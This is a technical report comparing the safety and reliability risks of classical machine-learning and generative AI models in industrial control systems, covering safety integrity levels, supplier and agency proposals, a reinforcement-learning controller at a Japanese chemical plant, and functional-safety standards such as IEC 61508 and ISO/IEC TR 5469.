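# Generative AI and classical machine learning in industrial control systems: how their safety and reliability risks differ

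## Control systems, safety functions and the two kinds of model

An industrial control system consists of the sensors, controllers, networks and operator stations that run a physical process, such as a power station, a chemical plant, a waterworks or a factory line. It is a type of operational technology (OT), which is computing that monitors or changes physical equipment. These systems run mostly on fixed programs. Machine-learning models have worked alongside those programs for years, making forecasts and detecting faults, and plant owners are now adding generative models, chiefly large language models (LLMs), to give advice, write control code and, in trials, make decisions. The two kinds of model make different mistakes, and engineers, security agencies and regulators disagree about how much that difference should determine what each kind may do in a plant. The disagreement depends on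 what the layers of a control system do and on what counts as a safe failure.

### From the sensor to the shutdown valve

In a closed steel vessel, for example, a steam jacket may heat a liquid under pressure. A temperature sensor sends readings to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that repeatedly reads its inputs, runs its program and sets its outputs. The program compares the temperature with a setpoint, the target temperature, and opens or closes the steam valve slightly. NIST, the US standards institute, calls this arrangement of sensor, controller and actuator (here, the valve) a control loop in its 2023 guide to operational technology (OT) security, and gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. Loops can also be nested. The temperature loop may set the target for a faster loop that controls the steam flow, so that the inner loop corrects a dip in steam pressure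 before the liquid cools. Engineers use the term "regulatory control" for this fast feedback, which people are too slow and inconsistent to provide by hand.

The operator works over minutes. A screen shows temperature, pressure and alarms, and the operator can change the setpoint or take over the valve. In a plant spread over many sites, a supervisory computer collects the readings, in NIST's example every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends new setpoints back. Engineers and planners work more slowly, looking through months of stored readings and deciding over days when to clean the jacket or replace the valve. Software changes are similarly slow. NIST notes that owners must often plan an outage days or weeks ahead, and that equipment commonly stays in service for 10 to 15 years.

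A safety instrumented system works alongside these controls. It has its own pressure sensor, logic and shut-off valve in the steam line, and it closes that valve when the pressure crosses a preset limit, whatever the PLC is doing. It checks the pressure constantly, as the PLC does, but may go for years without acting. Designers traditionally kept it physically and logically apart from the control system so that a fault in one could not disable the other. Some newer products let the two exchange data or put both in one device, but the safety part must still meet the same standard, IEC 61511.

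Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) distinguishes trips from interlocks in its technical guidance on control systems. A trip acts after the process has left its safe limits. An interlock stops an operator or controller from taking an action that might start a hazard, for instance by keeping a steam valve shut while the vessel's lid is open. In everyday use, "interlock" often covers both, meaning a fixed rule that blocks an action or stops equipment when a condition is unsafe.

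Plants use several layers of protection, so no single layer has to be perfect. *Reliability of Safety Systems*, a set of lectures by Rausand at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, lists the usual ones: the control system itself, alarms with a defined operator response, the safety instrumented system, pressure relief devices, fire-fighting deluges, physical walls and evacuation. A layer counts as independent only if its designers can show that no common cause would disable it together with another. Operators are less reliable than outsiders tend to expect. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action about once in ten demands, and accepts a figure of one in a hundred only where the owner has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training.

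### Reliability, safety and the option of stopping

Reliability means that a function keeps working, and safety means that nobody comes to harm. The two often go together, but a plant can have one without the other. If the shut-off valve on the vessel closes every week for no reason, the plant is unreliable but safe from overpressure. Conversely, every part can work as specified and the vessel can still burst because nobody foresaw how the parts would interact. In Rausand's account, a safety instrumented system must therefore act when the process crosses the limit and must not act otherwise.

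How much a false shutdown matters depends on what happens when the plant stops. *System Reliability Engineering in the Age of Industry 4.0 (2024)* defines a fail-safe system as one that moves to a predefined safe state after a failure, even if that halts operation, and a fail-operational system as one that keeps its full function after a fault. Degraded operation falls between the two, with the system doing less but remaining safe. The vessel, as described so far, can be fail-safe because the liquid cools when the steam is cut.

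Now suppose that the liquid reacts and gives off its own heat. Cutting the steam is no longer enough, and cooling water and stirring must continue until the reaction has died down. HSE singles out such exothermic reactions as particularly demanding. The loss of a single utility can set off a runaway reaction. HSE gives the example of a stirrer that loses its blades. The shaft keeps turning at the right speed but the liquid stops losing heat, so HSE recommends measuring the shaft's torque instead of its speed. Protection in such a plant has to be active, either by emergency cooling or by injecting a chemical that stops the reaction, and it needs power and water just when something has gone wrong. Rausand notes more generally that some safe states exist only as long as somebody or something keeps controlling the equipment.

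A power grid is an even harder case. NIST describes how the loss of a communications link could take a large generating unit offline, upset the balance of the grid and start a cascade of blackouts that reaches water treatment, refineries and pipelines. Even a safe shutdown of one machine may endanger people far away. Switching off a learned model when in doubt is therefore a sound rule only where something else can take over. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from nine agencies in seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, tells owners to keep a way back to conventional automation or manual control.

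### How rarely a safety function may fail

The international standard IEC 61508 grades safety functions by four safety integrity levels (SILs). The grade applies to the complete function, from sensor through logic to valve, and HSE remarks that the valve end is frequently the least reliable part. For a function that has to act no more than once a year, the measure is the probability that it fails when the process needs it. For one that must act more often, or all the time, it is the rate of dangerous failures per hour. Rausand gives these bands:

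| Level | Probability of failure on demand (demands at most once a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous demand) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

Each level is ten times stricter than the one before it. A rough calculation for the vessel shows how a model can affect safety without touching the safety system. HSE does not let anyone claim a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour for an ordinary control system, which is about one failure in 11 years. If every such failure drives the pressure to its limit, and a SIL 2 function with a failure probability of 0.005 protects the vessel, the function fails on one demand in 200, which gives one overpressure in roughly 2,300 years. If the owner then replaces the control program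 with a learned model that drives the vessel to its limit ten times as often, the interval shrinks to about 230 years, even though the safety system is unchanged. If the model does so a little over eleven times as often, demands come more than once a year and the function moves into the stricter regime in the right-hand column.

The multiplication holds only if the two layers fail independently. If the model and the safety system both depend on the same faulty pressure sensor, the 0.005 figure is of little use. HSE asks designers both to account for control failures that raise the demand on the safety system and to keep the control and safety systems separate.

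Software of any kind is also difficult to place in such a table. Hardware wears out at random, and engineers can estimate the rate from experience. The standard calls a design error a systematic failure. It produces the same fault whenever the same conditions return, and only a change of design or procedure removes it. A trained model's errors are systematic in this sense because they come from its data and construction, not from wear. A second identical copy therefore adds little protection. HSE describes duplicate control processors without diversity as "extremely vulnerable to common mode failure".

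### What separates a classical from a generative model

In this report, a classical model is one that engineers have trained for a single narrow task and that returns a number, a class, an alarm or a setpoint. For example, a classical model for the vessel might estimate the thickness of the scale inside the steam jacket, as a single number in millimetres. Its input would be a fixed list of sensor values, such as steam flow, valve position and the temperatures on both sides of the jacket wall. Engineers would train it on the plant's own records, including the scale thickness that technicians measured at each past cleaning.

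The model is a function, ŷ = f(x₁, …, xₙ; θ), where x₁, …, xₙ are the sensor values, ŷ is the estimate and θ is the set of model parameters. In the simplest version, f is a weighted sum and θ is the list of weights. A neural network computes many weighted sums in layers and applies a nonlinear function between layers, so it can represent relations that no straight line fits. Training adjusts θ to bring the estimates as close as possible to the recorded values, usually by minimizing the average squared difference. Engineers then commonly freeze the parameters, after which the model computes each estimate from the sensor values in a single pass.

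A generative model produces open-ended output, such as text, program code or a plan. The kind that matters most here is the LLM, which is trained on a very large, general body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers then train it further to follow instructions. Its input can be almost anything that fits into text, such as an alarm log, a page of the manual and a question from the operator. The model computes a probability for every possible next token given the tokens so far, P(tₖ₊₁ | t₁, …, tₖ). The software picks one, appends it and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete.

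The model usually picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much, so the same question can bring different replies. The number of possible replies matters more for a plant. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible sequences of 100 tokens. Most are gibberish, but the coherent ones still include an estimate of the scale, a cleaning schedule, a replacement PLC program and a fluent paragraph about a sensor that the vessel does not have. The classical model outputs only an estimate of the scale's thickness, though that estimate can be badly wrong.

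This distinction does not match the terms security agencies use. CISA treats LLMs as an advanced form of machine learning and separates both from traditional statistical modelling, such as regression. Its definition of AI is broad enough to include ladder logic, the fixed rule programs that PLCs have run for decades. Those programs do not learn from data, so they are neither classical nor generative models as the terms are used here. CISA uses "AI agent" for software that takes actions by itself. An agent may run on an LLM or on a combination of other machine-learning techniques, so the term is not a synonym for "generative model".

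Some systems are harder to classify. In reinforcement learning, a program learns a control policy by trying actions, mostly in a simulator, and being rewarded for good results. The policy counts as classical because it returns a valve position or a setpoint, but it acts on the process, so its errors reach the equipment directly, whereas a forecasting model only provides information to someone. Deep networks with one task are also classical, even though they may contain millions of parameters and be as hard to interpret as an LLM. A network that looks for leaks in camera images, for example, can only return "leak" or "no leak".

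Pretrained time-series models are the hardest to classify. Their developers train them on many data series from unrelated fields, and a plant can then use them to forecast its own temperatures with little or no local training. Some divide the range of values into bins, treat each bin as a token and sample a forecast much as an LLM samples a sentence. Their output is still a series of numbers that an engineer can compare with physical limits, so they resemble classical models in the harm a single output can do. However, they are closer to LLMs when it comes to whether their training data resemble the plant. A rule that refers only to "generative AI" leaves it unclear which requirements apply to them.

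### Where plants use them

Engineers commonly describe the layers of a plant by the Purdue model, which numbers them from the field devices at level 0 to the company's business networks at levels 4 and 5. The agencies' guidance of December 2025 places AI on this ladder as follows, with the vessel added here as illustration:

| Purdue level | In the vessel example | Uses of AI that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|
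| 0: field devices | Temperature sensor, steam valve | Source of data for training models and spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | PLC | Small pretrained models for anomaly detection, load balancing or keeping a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Operator screen | Early signs of equipment faults, with an alert to the operator |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Store of past readings | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
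| 4 and 5: business networks | Planning, purchasing, reporting | Workflow optimisation with LLMs and agents; analysis of plant data together with office data |

According to CISA, predictive models are typically found at levels 0 to 3 and LLMs at levels 4 and 5, possibly working on data exported from the plant. The table mixes established and potential uses and does not count installations, so it is better evidence of what nine agencies consider normal than of what plants have installed. One reason for the pattern is speed. A small trained function can finish within a PLC's cycle, whereas an LLM generating a long reply token by token may need seconds, which is acceptable for advising an operator but too slow for a fast control loop. Another reason is that the agencies doubt LLMs' reliability, and they advise against using them for safety decisions.

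A model's output can end up at a different level from the one where the model runs. An engineer at an office computer may have an LLM write a control program and then load that program into the PLC. The LLM runs at level 4, but the program opens and closes the steam valve at level 1. A network barrier that keeps the LLM away from the controllers does not block this route.

While parts of IEC 61508 were still in draft, HSE said in guidance that expert systems, programs that apply stored rules of expertise, normally supported operators. It called direct control of a process by an expert or learning system "novel", a warning that would have applied to the small models in today's controllers.

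Good adoption figures are scarce. In July, Nozomi Networks (2026) published results from a Takepoint Research survey that it sponsored with BlastWave and the trade outlet Industrial Cyber. While 87.7 per cent of respondents were using, evaluating, piloting or planning AI for OT cybersecurity, only 7.9 per cent had deployed it for several security functions. Agentic AI was in production for 5.0 per cent of respondents and in a pilot or proof of concept for another 16.2 per cent. The most common uses of AI were detecting threats (33.8 per cent) and monitoring networks for anomalies (31.5 per cent).

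Nozomi and BlastWave both sell security products for industrial plants, and their announcement gives no sample size. Its headline number combines firms that use AI with firms that plan to. Most importantly, the figures concern the defence of plant networks. They do not separate classical from generative models, and they include no share for models that set a valve or a setpoint. The figure closest to physical control is that only 11.9 per cent of respondents had formally reviewed where AI decisions could reach the physical process, the safety systems or the running of the plant.

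## The case for barring only generative models from autonomous control

In *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure*, a briefing published in April 2025 by the International Society of Automation (ISA), a professional body for automation engineers, a group of control-system suppliers proposed a rule based on the type of model. Classical models may run critical plant equipment by themselves, but generative models may only advise a person, who then decides.

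The briefing supports research by Tim Roxey, a former chief security officer of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid. ABB, Honeywell, Rockwell Automation, Schneider Electric and other suppliers took part, as did staff of NERC and Idaho National Laboratory. The briefing is not an official ISA position. Most control-system suppliers already offer AI products, so they have a commercial interest in a rule that allows machine learning to be used for autonomous control, although the rule also limits what they can sell.

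### Three levels of criticality

The working group calls its limit a "bright line". It grades the system under control, not the model, by the harm that a failure could do. In a nuclear plant the highest grade covers the safety-related systems, which must keep working during and after the accidents that the plant's designers planned for. On the grid it covers control systems whose misoperation could start a cascading outage. The main provisions are as follows:

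| Criticality of the controlled system | What a generative model may do | What machine learning may do | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest: extreme consequences | Guide the operator, including in conversation | Control a closed loop in the operator's place, even in advanced safety instrumented systems | Generative: the operator. Machine learning: the model |
| Middle: moderate consequences | Recommend specific actions | Tell operators about possible actions and carry them out | Generative: the operator. Machine learning: the model |
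| Lowest | Work as a virtual assistant and take limited actions | Act with full autonomy | Generative: the model, within limits. Machine learning: the model |

In a closed loop of this kind, the model's output goes to the equipment without a person in between. For the steam-heated vessel, the top row would let a learned model close the shut-off valve in place of the safety system. An LLM could explain the pressure alarm to the operator but could not control the valve. The working group calls this operator the "command broker", who decides whether to carry out what the model proposes.

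*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* attaches conditions to autonomous control by machine learning. At the two upper levels, it requires red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave, for both machine-learning and generative models. It also makes testability part of quality assurance for a machine-learning system and asks for extensive testing of a generative one.

The document is not quite consistent about where to bar generative models from autonomous control. The working group bars them only at the highest level but requires a command broker at the middle level, so they may act alone only at the lowest. In another passage, the group wants regulators to restrict "AI" in safety-related nuclear systems, without exempting machine learning. The table is more specific, and the group's main argument supports the table's version.

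### Why testability decides who may act

The argument comes from nuclear engineering. Until the 1990s, American nuclear plants used circuit boards for some safety-related controls. The boards adjusted the flow of feedwater or shut the reactor down without an operator, and engineers could test their logic circuits thoroughly. By the early 2010s, small computers had replaced the boards. Their software was well over 20,000 lines long, and some engineers regard 20,000 lines as the upper limit for formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified for every permitted input.

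From this history the working group reasons roughly as follows. Owners of control systems whose failure could kill hundreds of people or cost billions of dollars need assurance before putting them into service. A test gives that assurance only if the system will behave in the plant as it did in the test. Classical machine learning can meet this condition because its algorithms can be deterministic (the same input always gives the same output) and engineers can mostly verify them by semi-formal methods, such as deriving the governing equations from first principles. Generative models do not meet it, because their output can change between runs on the same input and they are far too complex for present methods of verification. The working group therefore concludes that only classical machine learning may control these systems autonomously.

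Barring only generative models is attractive because engineers can test some classical models on every possible input. Suppose a small frozen model sets the vessel's steam valve from two readings, temperature and pressure, each rounded to one of 100 values. Engineers can run all 10,000 combinations and record the results, and the valve will respond in service exactly as recorded. They can't make such a record for an LLM that reads the alarm log and shift notes and then writes an instruction. Even if they tested it on last night's log, it might reply differently to the same log tonight.

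The premise about machine learning is weaker than the table suggests. The working group says that such algorithms *can* be deterministic, but it also describes them as learning and adjusting while in use. Once a model adjusts itself, it is no longer the model that engineers tested. The argument therefore applies only to frozen models, or to models that engineers retest after each change, a condition the table omits. Whether determinism deserves so much weight is also in dispute.

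The nuclear history supports drawing the line at generative models less firmly than the group suggests, because regulators and engineers already had ways to accept software that nobody could fully verify. When the new controllers proved too complex for formal proof, their owners offered the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission performance tests instead, and the commission approved the upgrades. For some systems whose failure would have extremely serious consequences, engineers put the complex controller inside a simpler logic device that they could test completely.

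The working group's example of a generative tool is an assistant for the shift technical advisor, a senior reactor operator who supports the control room. The tool would monitor the plant's safety readings and suggest a range of conditions to keep the reactor within during an accident. The group considers current models capable of this but would not let the tool act automatically. In the same plant, the group would let machine-learning devices trip the reactor or make fine adjustments to the feedwater. The group reports that such devices are already working well, but names no plant and gives no failure rate.

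A fixed rule also has a practical advantage over case-by-case judgement. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* includes a speculative story in which grid operators first find AI tools helpful, then depend on them, and finally let them switch the grid's breakers because they have proved faster and less prone to error. Each step looks reasonable to the operators. A limit set by regulators in advance would prevent the last step, and suppliers would know what they can safely invest in.

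### A learned controller on a distillation column

A chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, provides better evidence for letting a classical model act alone. The plant, formerly owned by JSR and now by ENEOS Materials, makes butadiene for synthetic rubber. A distillation column there separates butadiene from substances with similar boiling points. Conventional controllers could not cope with changes in the weather and other disturbances, so operators had to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible.

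Yokogawa, a Japanese supplier of control systems, replaced the operators' adjustments with a reinforcement-learning model. Engineers first trained it on a plant simulator, then compared its behaviour with past and live plant data and asked experienced operators whether they agreed with its instructions. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, the operators next spent six months reviewing the model's proposals and entering by hand the ones they accepted.

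*Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), from the Japanese government's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, describes the project at this stage. The operator judged whether each value the model proposed was appropriate. The developers had to keep the model's output within the equipment's safe operating range, and the interlocks and alarms were independent of the model. The classical model spent half a year under what the table calls a command broker before it was allowed to act on its own.

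From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the model set the valves directly. Yokogawa (2022) reported that it ran continuously for 840 hours, that people had to do little more than monitor it, and that all the product met its specification. But in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of.

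ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system after about a year of trials. Yokogawa (2023) reported that it cut steam use and the related carbon dioxide emissions by 40 per cent compared with manual control, and that operation stayed stable while the outside temperature varied by about 40°C over the year. At a Yokogawa conference in 2026, the ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura said the technology had run for more than four years without model-related problems.

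A larger installation followed at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) announced that it had put several coordinated learning agents in control of the unit that removes acid gases. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* reports early results of 10 to 15 per cent less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases) and about 5 per cent less electricity, with a detailed evaluation still under way.

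The companies reported these figures themselves, and Yokogawa sponsored the 2026 coverage. Even so, a model that has set real valves for four years is much stronger evidence than a simulation. It shows that a classical model can take over a control task that conventional automation could not handle.

The Yokkaichi example does not show that such a model belongs in a safety instrumented system. The model worked within rule-based limits, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch back to conventional control at any time. As Sakura told the conference, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". The task was also forgiving, since people had previously managed it by making an adjustment every 15 minutes. ENEOS had chosen it because it had a clear objective and useful data, and left conventional controllers in place where they already worked well.

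Four years is also a short time by the standards of functional safety. If the column never stopped, it comes to about 35,000 hours. Suppose dangerous failures occur at random at a constant rate λ. The chance of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−λT), which stays above 5 per cent until λ reaches about 3/T. A clean record of 35,000 hours therefore cannot rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, rates up to about 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or one failure every 16 months. The model would have to run for about 34 years without a dangerous failure to bring that upper limit down to 10⁻⁵ per hour, HSE's limit for an ordinary control system.

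The record also covers more than one version of the model. Yokogawa said in 2023 that the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. It later reported that a new, more stable version started work after the shutdown in April 2022, and that plant staff were still refining the model. Both statements can be true if the old version could have handled the modifications, but then most of the four years are evidence about the new version. The companies base their safety case on the simulator, the checks against data, the independent interlocks and a plan for AI malfunctions, not on determinism.

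### Where the security agencies draw the line

Eight months after the ISA briefing, CISA and its partner agencies took a similar position on LLMs and a more cautious one on other models. They state in their guidance that AI such as LLMs "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology. The suppliers object mainly to the variability of a generative model's answers, while CISA warns that AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can hallucinate, producing a plausible but false answer or reading. An LLM that gave the same false answer every time would satisfy the suppliers' demand for repeatability but would not address the agencies' concern.

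The agencies also advise owners to limit active control by any kind of AI without a human in the loop, because of safety and delays. They warn that when a model directly influences control, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Their advice differs from the suppliers' table, which lists autonomous machine learning as acceptable at every level.

Limiting such control still permits some of it, and CISA's examples include small models in local controllers. Where AI changes the control logic, the agencies recommend safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or set points at which a person must step in. The column at Yokkaichi fits this advice fairly well. A learned model inside a safety instrumented system would fit it much less well, since the agencies caution that AI may not meet the safety standards required for certification. Owners need not follow either the agencies'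 guidance, which is voluntary, or the suppliers' line, which is a proposal to regulators.

### The overloaded feeder

The hardest test of a rule that bars only generative models is a fictional incident that the suppliers wrote in *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure*. An operator at an electricity distributor decides how much power an electric-car charging station may draw. He follows his AI assistant's advice to set the limit according to a day-ahead forecast from a support vector machine, a classical method that fits a curve or a boundary to past data. The forecast is wrong, the cars draw more power than is available, and the feeder (the line that supplies the area) overloads and disconnects. The operator then reduces the charging load by hand while a colleague reroutes power to restore the feeder.

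This error could have occurred without any mistake by a generative model. It came from a support vector machine, a kind of model that a rule barring only generative models would still allow in autonomous control, and a person had approved the limit. According to the paper, the assistant could also have worked in a closed loop, which puts the event at the highest criticality. At that level, the paper's table would have allowed the forecasting model to set the limit without human approval.

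The suppliers answer that a cross-check was missing. The system that managed the charging station had no link to live grid data, so nothing compared the forecast with the actual load. If the forecast showed 2 megawatts to spare, for example, and live readings showed only 1, a simple program could have held the chargers to 1. The investigators in the story conclude that such checks could have prevented the outage.

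This is a good reply to anyone who wants to keep classical models out of control altogether. The incident is invented, so it isn't evidence of how often such forecasts fail, and the remedy is ordinary engineering. But the reply gives less support to a rule that bars only generative models. The support vector machine would have returned the same wrong forecast however often the operator ran it, and tests on past days could have measured its typical error without revealing that this day would be different. The suppliers' remedy protects the system by using live data, and it would have worked equally well if an LLM had proposed the limit.

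## The case for asking the same evidence of every learned model

The live-data check that the suppliers prescribed for the overloaded feeder would have worked no matter what kind of model had proposed the limit. Functional-safety engineers, who design protective functions and must show that they work, reason about learned models in much the same way. They think that what a model is allowed to do should depend on its function and on the evidence that it performs that function well enough, and that whether it is generative matters only to the extent that it affects this evidence.

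Asking the same evidence of every learned model follows from how safety functions are already graded. A speaker at an ISA (2024) safety event explained that engineers derive each function's SIL from an analysis of the plant's hazards and risks. The required SIL therefore depends on the task, so if closing the vessel's steam valve has to meet SIL 2, any relay, PLC program or neural network that does it has to meet SIL 2.

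### Random and systematic failure

A cracked solder joint in a pressure sensor is a random hardware failure, whereas a shutdown limit mistyped as 15 bar instead of 10 is a systematic one. The two kinds call for different evidence. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024) explains that developers must show that the probability of random failures stays below a set maximum. They must use development methods that avoid systematic errors.

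A trained model's errors are systematic. Suppose a neural network analyses a pump's vibration and stops the pump before it runs dry, but all its training recordings come from summer. In winter the network may classify a dry pump as healthy, and it will keep doing so until engineers retrain it or redesign the system around it. An LLM that samples its words partly at random may give a wrong instruction in only three runs out of ten. This error is also systematic, although it looks more like a random failure, because the model's parameters, settings and prompt determine how often it occurs. Replacing the computer would not change that frequency.

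A good accuracy score is therefore weak evidence. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, notes that AI models typically aim for 80 to 99 per cent accuracy, far short of what a SIL requires, and gives this as the reason such functions do not currently use AI. Accuracy and failure rates have different units, but the pump example shows roughly how large the gap is. If the network decides once a second and is right 99 per cent of the time, it makes about 36 wrong decisions an hour. SIL 1 allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours of frequent or continuous demand, which is 360 million decisions. Many of the wrong decisions would be harmless or would repeat the same mistake, so these figures overstate the gap, but it is still very large.

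A long service record can't easily supply the missing evidence either. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) lists 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1, which would take a single pump about 340 years. Even then, the record would be evidence only about conditions like those the pump had run under.

### AI in the current edition of IEC 61508

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010 and has little on AI. A table in Part 3, on software, rates techniques, including AI used for fault correction, by SIL. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, from the chip maker Analog Devices, summarises the rating for AI as neutral at SIL 1 and "not recommended" at any higher level.

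Analog Devices takes this as guidance on AI in general, but *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* interprets it more narrowly. In that reading, the standard means AI used to correct faults in a control system or to reconfigure it after a fault, and a system that reconfigured itself this way would be unpredictable. A network whose ordinary function is to trip a pump does neither, so on this interpretation the rating does not apply to it.

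The narrower interpretation fits the words "fault correction" better, but a developer who uses it to avoid the "not recommended" rating still has no approved way to show that the network is safe. *AI at work* (2021) points out that IEC 61508 does not deal with the specifics of AI systems, let alone systems that learn.

Safety standards use the SIL to choose which measures developers must take against software faults. In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, Adler and Klaes (2022) argue that this method can hardly work for machine learning. They propose using assurance cases instead, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. If they are right, asking for "the same evidence" has to mean applying the same burden of proof to every technology rather than the same checklist.

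### Three technology classes and six usage levels

*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024), a technical report, sets out the most detailed scheme of this kind, which rates an AI component on two scales. The Bureau of Indian Standards published an identical national edition under the same title in 2024.

One scale is how far existing safety methods apply to the technology:

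- Class I: engineers can develop and review it with existing functional-safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards cover only part of what is needed, but engineers can identify further methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- Class III: existing standards do not suffice, and nobody knows of further methods that would.

A weighted sum of five sensor readings, with weights an engineer chose and can explain, would normally be class I. A model that learned its weights from data can also be class I if engineers can analyse and verify them afterwards. A neural network usually can't, because it has too many interdependent parameters. TR 5469 attributes this difficulty to the lack of a specification. A conventional trip program starts from a written requirement, such as "stop the pump if suction pressure stays below 0.5 bar for two seconds", and a tester can check the program against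 it. A trained network has data in place of that requirement, and engineers who add recordings of cold pumps to fix the January error may also change how the network treats hot ones. Within one product, the software library that does the network's arithmetic may be class I while the deep network that runs on it is class II or III.

The other scale is how close the AI stands to the safety function. The examples from the steam-heated vessel are added here.

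| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety system and can make its decisions automatically | A network closes the shut-off valve |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system but can't make its decisions | A network checks the pressure sensor for faults |
| B1 | Helps to develop the safety system, and the resulting function can decide automatically | An AI tool writes the shutdown logic |
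| B2 | Helps to develop the safety system, with no automatic decisions | An AI tool sorts test results for the engineers |
| C | Stands outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A learned controller pushes the pressure to its limit more often |
| D | Stands outside the safety function, and separation keeps it from having any effect | A model on an isolated computer forecasts the cost of steam |

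Level C covers much of industrial AI. The committee's example is a technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, as the learned controller did in the earlier vessel calculation. The controller at Yokkaichi would also fall under Level C.

Engineers then combine the scales. For class I, they can use existing standards at every level. For class II at levels A1 to C, they have to work out an "appropriate set of requirements" for the application. For class III at those levels, the committee knew of no adequate set when it published the report in January 2024. At level D, existing standards are enough for any class because the safety function does not depend on the AI. A model may keep learning in service only at level D.

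### Four systems on both scales

TR 5469 has no separate category for generative models, so the four placings below are the author's reading and not ISO/IEC's.

| System | Technology class | Usage level |
|---|---|---|
| Load forecast shown to a grid operator | I for a regression with a few checkable weights; II for a support vector machine or a small network | C |
| Neural network that trips a pump | II if it is small and frozen and its inputs stay within known ranges; otherwise III | A1 |
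| LLM adviser in a control room | III | C, or A2 if it is part of the safety system |
| LLM that drafts PLC code | III for the LLM; engineers can assess the finished code as ordinary software | B1 for a safety controller, C for an ordinary one |

Having a person read the forecast is not enough to place it at level D. A person also approved the limit on the fictional feeder, and the overload still happened. Level D would be reasonable if only the purchasing department used the forecast.

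The pump network is at A1 only if stopping the pump is a safety function, for instance because running dry could release a flammable liquid. If stopping the pump only protects a bearing, the network is outside the safety function and has to meet lower requirements. The same model can need very different evidence in two plants.

TR 5469 is stricter about the LLM adviser than the suppliers' proposal in *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure*, which lets a generative model guide the operator even at the highest level of criticality. Under TR 5469, a class III adviser at level C has no accepted route to approval. The committee also cautions that human oversight sometimes doesn't reduce the risk enough and can add new risks. The suppliers would let machine learning operate advanced safety instrumented systems, while TR 5469 requires extra evidence for a class II network there and offers no route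 for a class III one. A technical report gives guidance, and an empty space in its table records a lack of known methods, so neither result is a prohibition. An owner could still use the adviser at level D, for example to explain past shifts to trainees.

LLM-written code is different because the LLM finishes its work before the plant runs. Engineers can review and test the finished program as they would a colleague's, but they still have to decide how far to trust the tool. IEC (2026) lists new requirements for off-line support tools among the changes to part 3 of IEC 61508. The contents list of the 2025 draft, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), includes a step that classifies each tool by how developers use it. An LLM that writes shutdown logic would presumably need different checks from one that drafts comments.

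### The third edition and TS 22440

The next edition of IEC 61508 will adopt this classification. According to the British standards body BSI's notice of the draft, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems. Part 1*, part 1 applies to class I algorithms, and to class II algorithms together with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. It makes no such provision for class III. It does allow a SIL for hardware running any class of algorithm, so a supplier could truthfully offer an LLM on SIL 3 hardware even though the LLM itself had no SIL.

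The IEC (2026) catalogue entry shows that voting on part 1 closes on 13 November 2026 and does not list the edition as published. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, is a technical specification in three parts. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, part 1 contains requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system, and for AI used to design or verify safety functions. Engineers are to use part 1 with the existing safety standards. Part 2 gives guidance, and part 3 gives examples. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes a joint working group of AI and functional-safety experts, which matters because the two fields use words such as "validation" differently.

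ISO/IEC registered part 1 as a project in May 2024. Part 3 was still a committee draft when its comment period closed, according to ISO/IEC's schedule, on 11 April 2026. If the third edition of IEC 61508 appears first, it will refer developers of class II systems to unpublished requirements. Until those requirements are published, "appropriate set of requirements" means whatever a developer and an assessor can agree on, and two assessors may reasonably differ.

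### What the demand would exclude

The most serious objection is that demanding evidence can lead to deaths. HSE's figure for operators is one failure in ten demands. If a learned detector would in fact catch half of the events that the operator misses, failures would drop to one in twenty, and a plant that left the detector out because nobody could prove this figure would be more dangerous than one that used it. Some tasks also have no conventional substitute, because nobody can write exact rules for, say, recognising a person in a camera image. *AI at work* notes that an earlier ISO/IEC report on AI simply refers designers of safety-critical functions to classic devices such as light barriers, which stop a machine when someone interrupts a beam.

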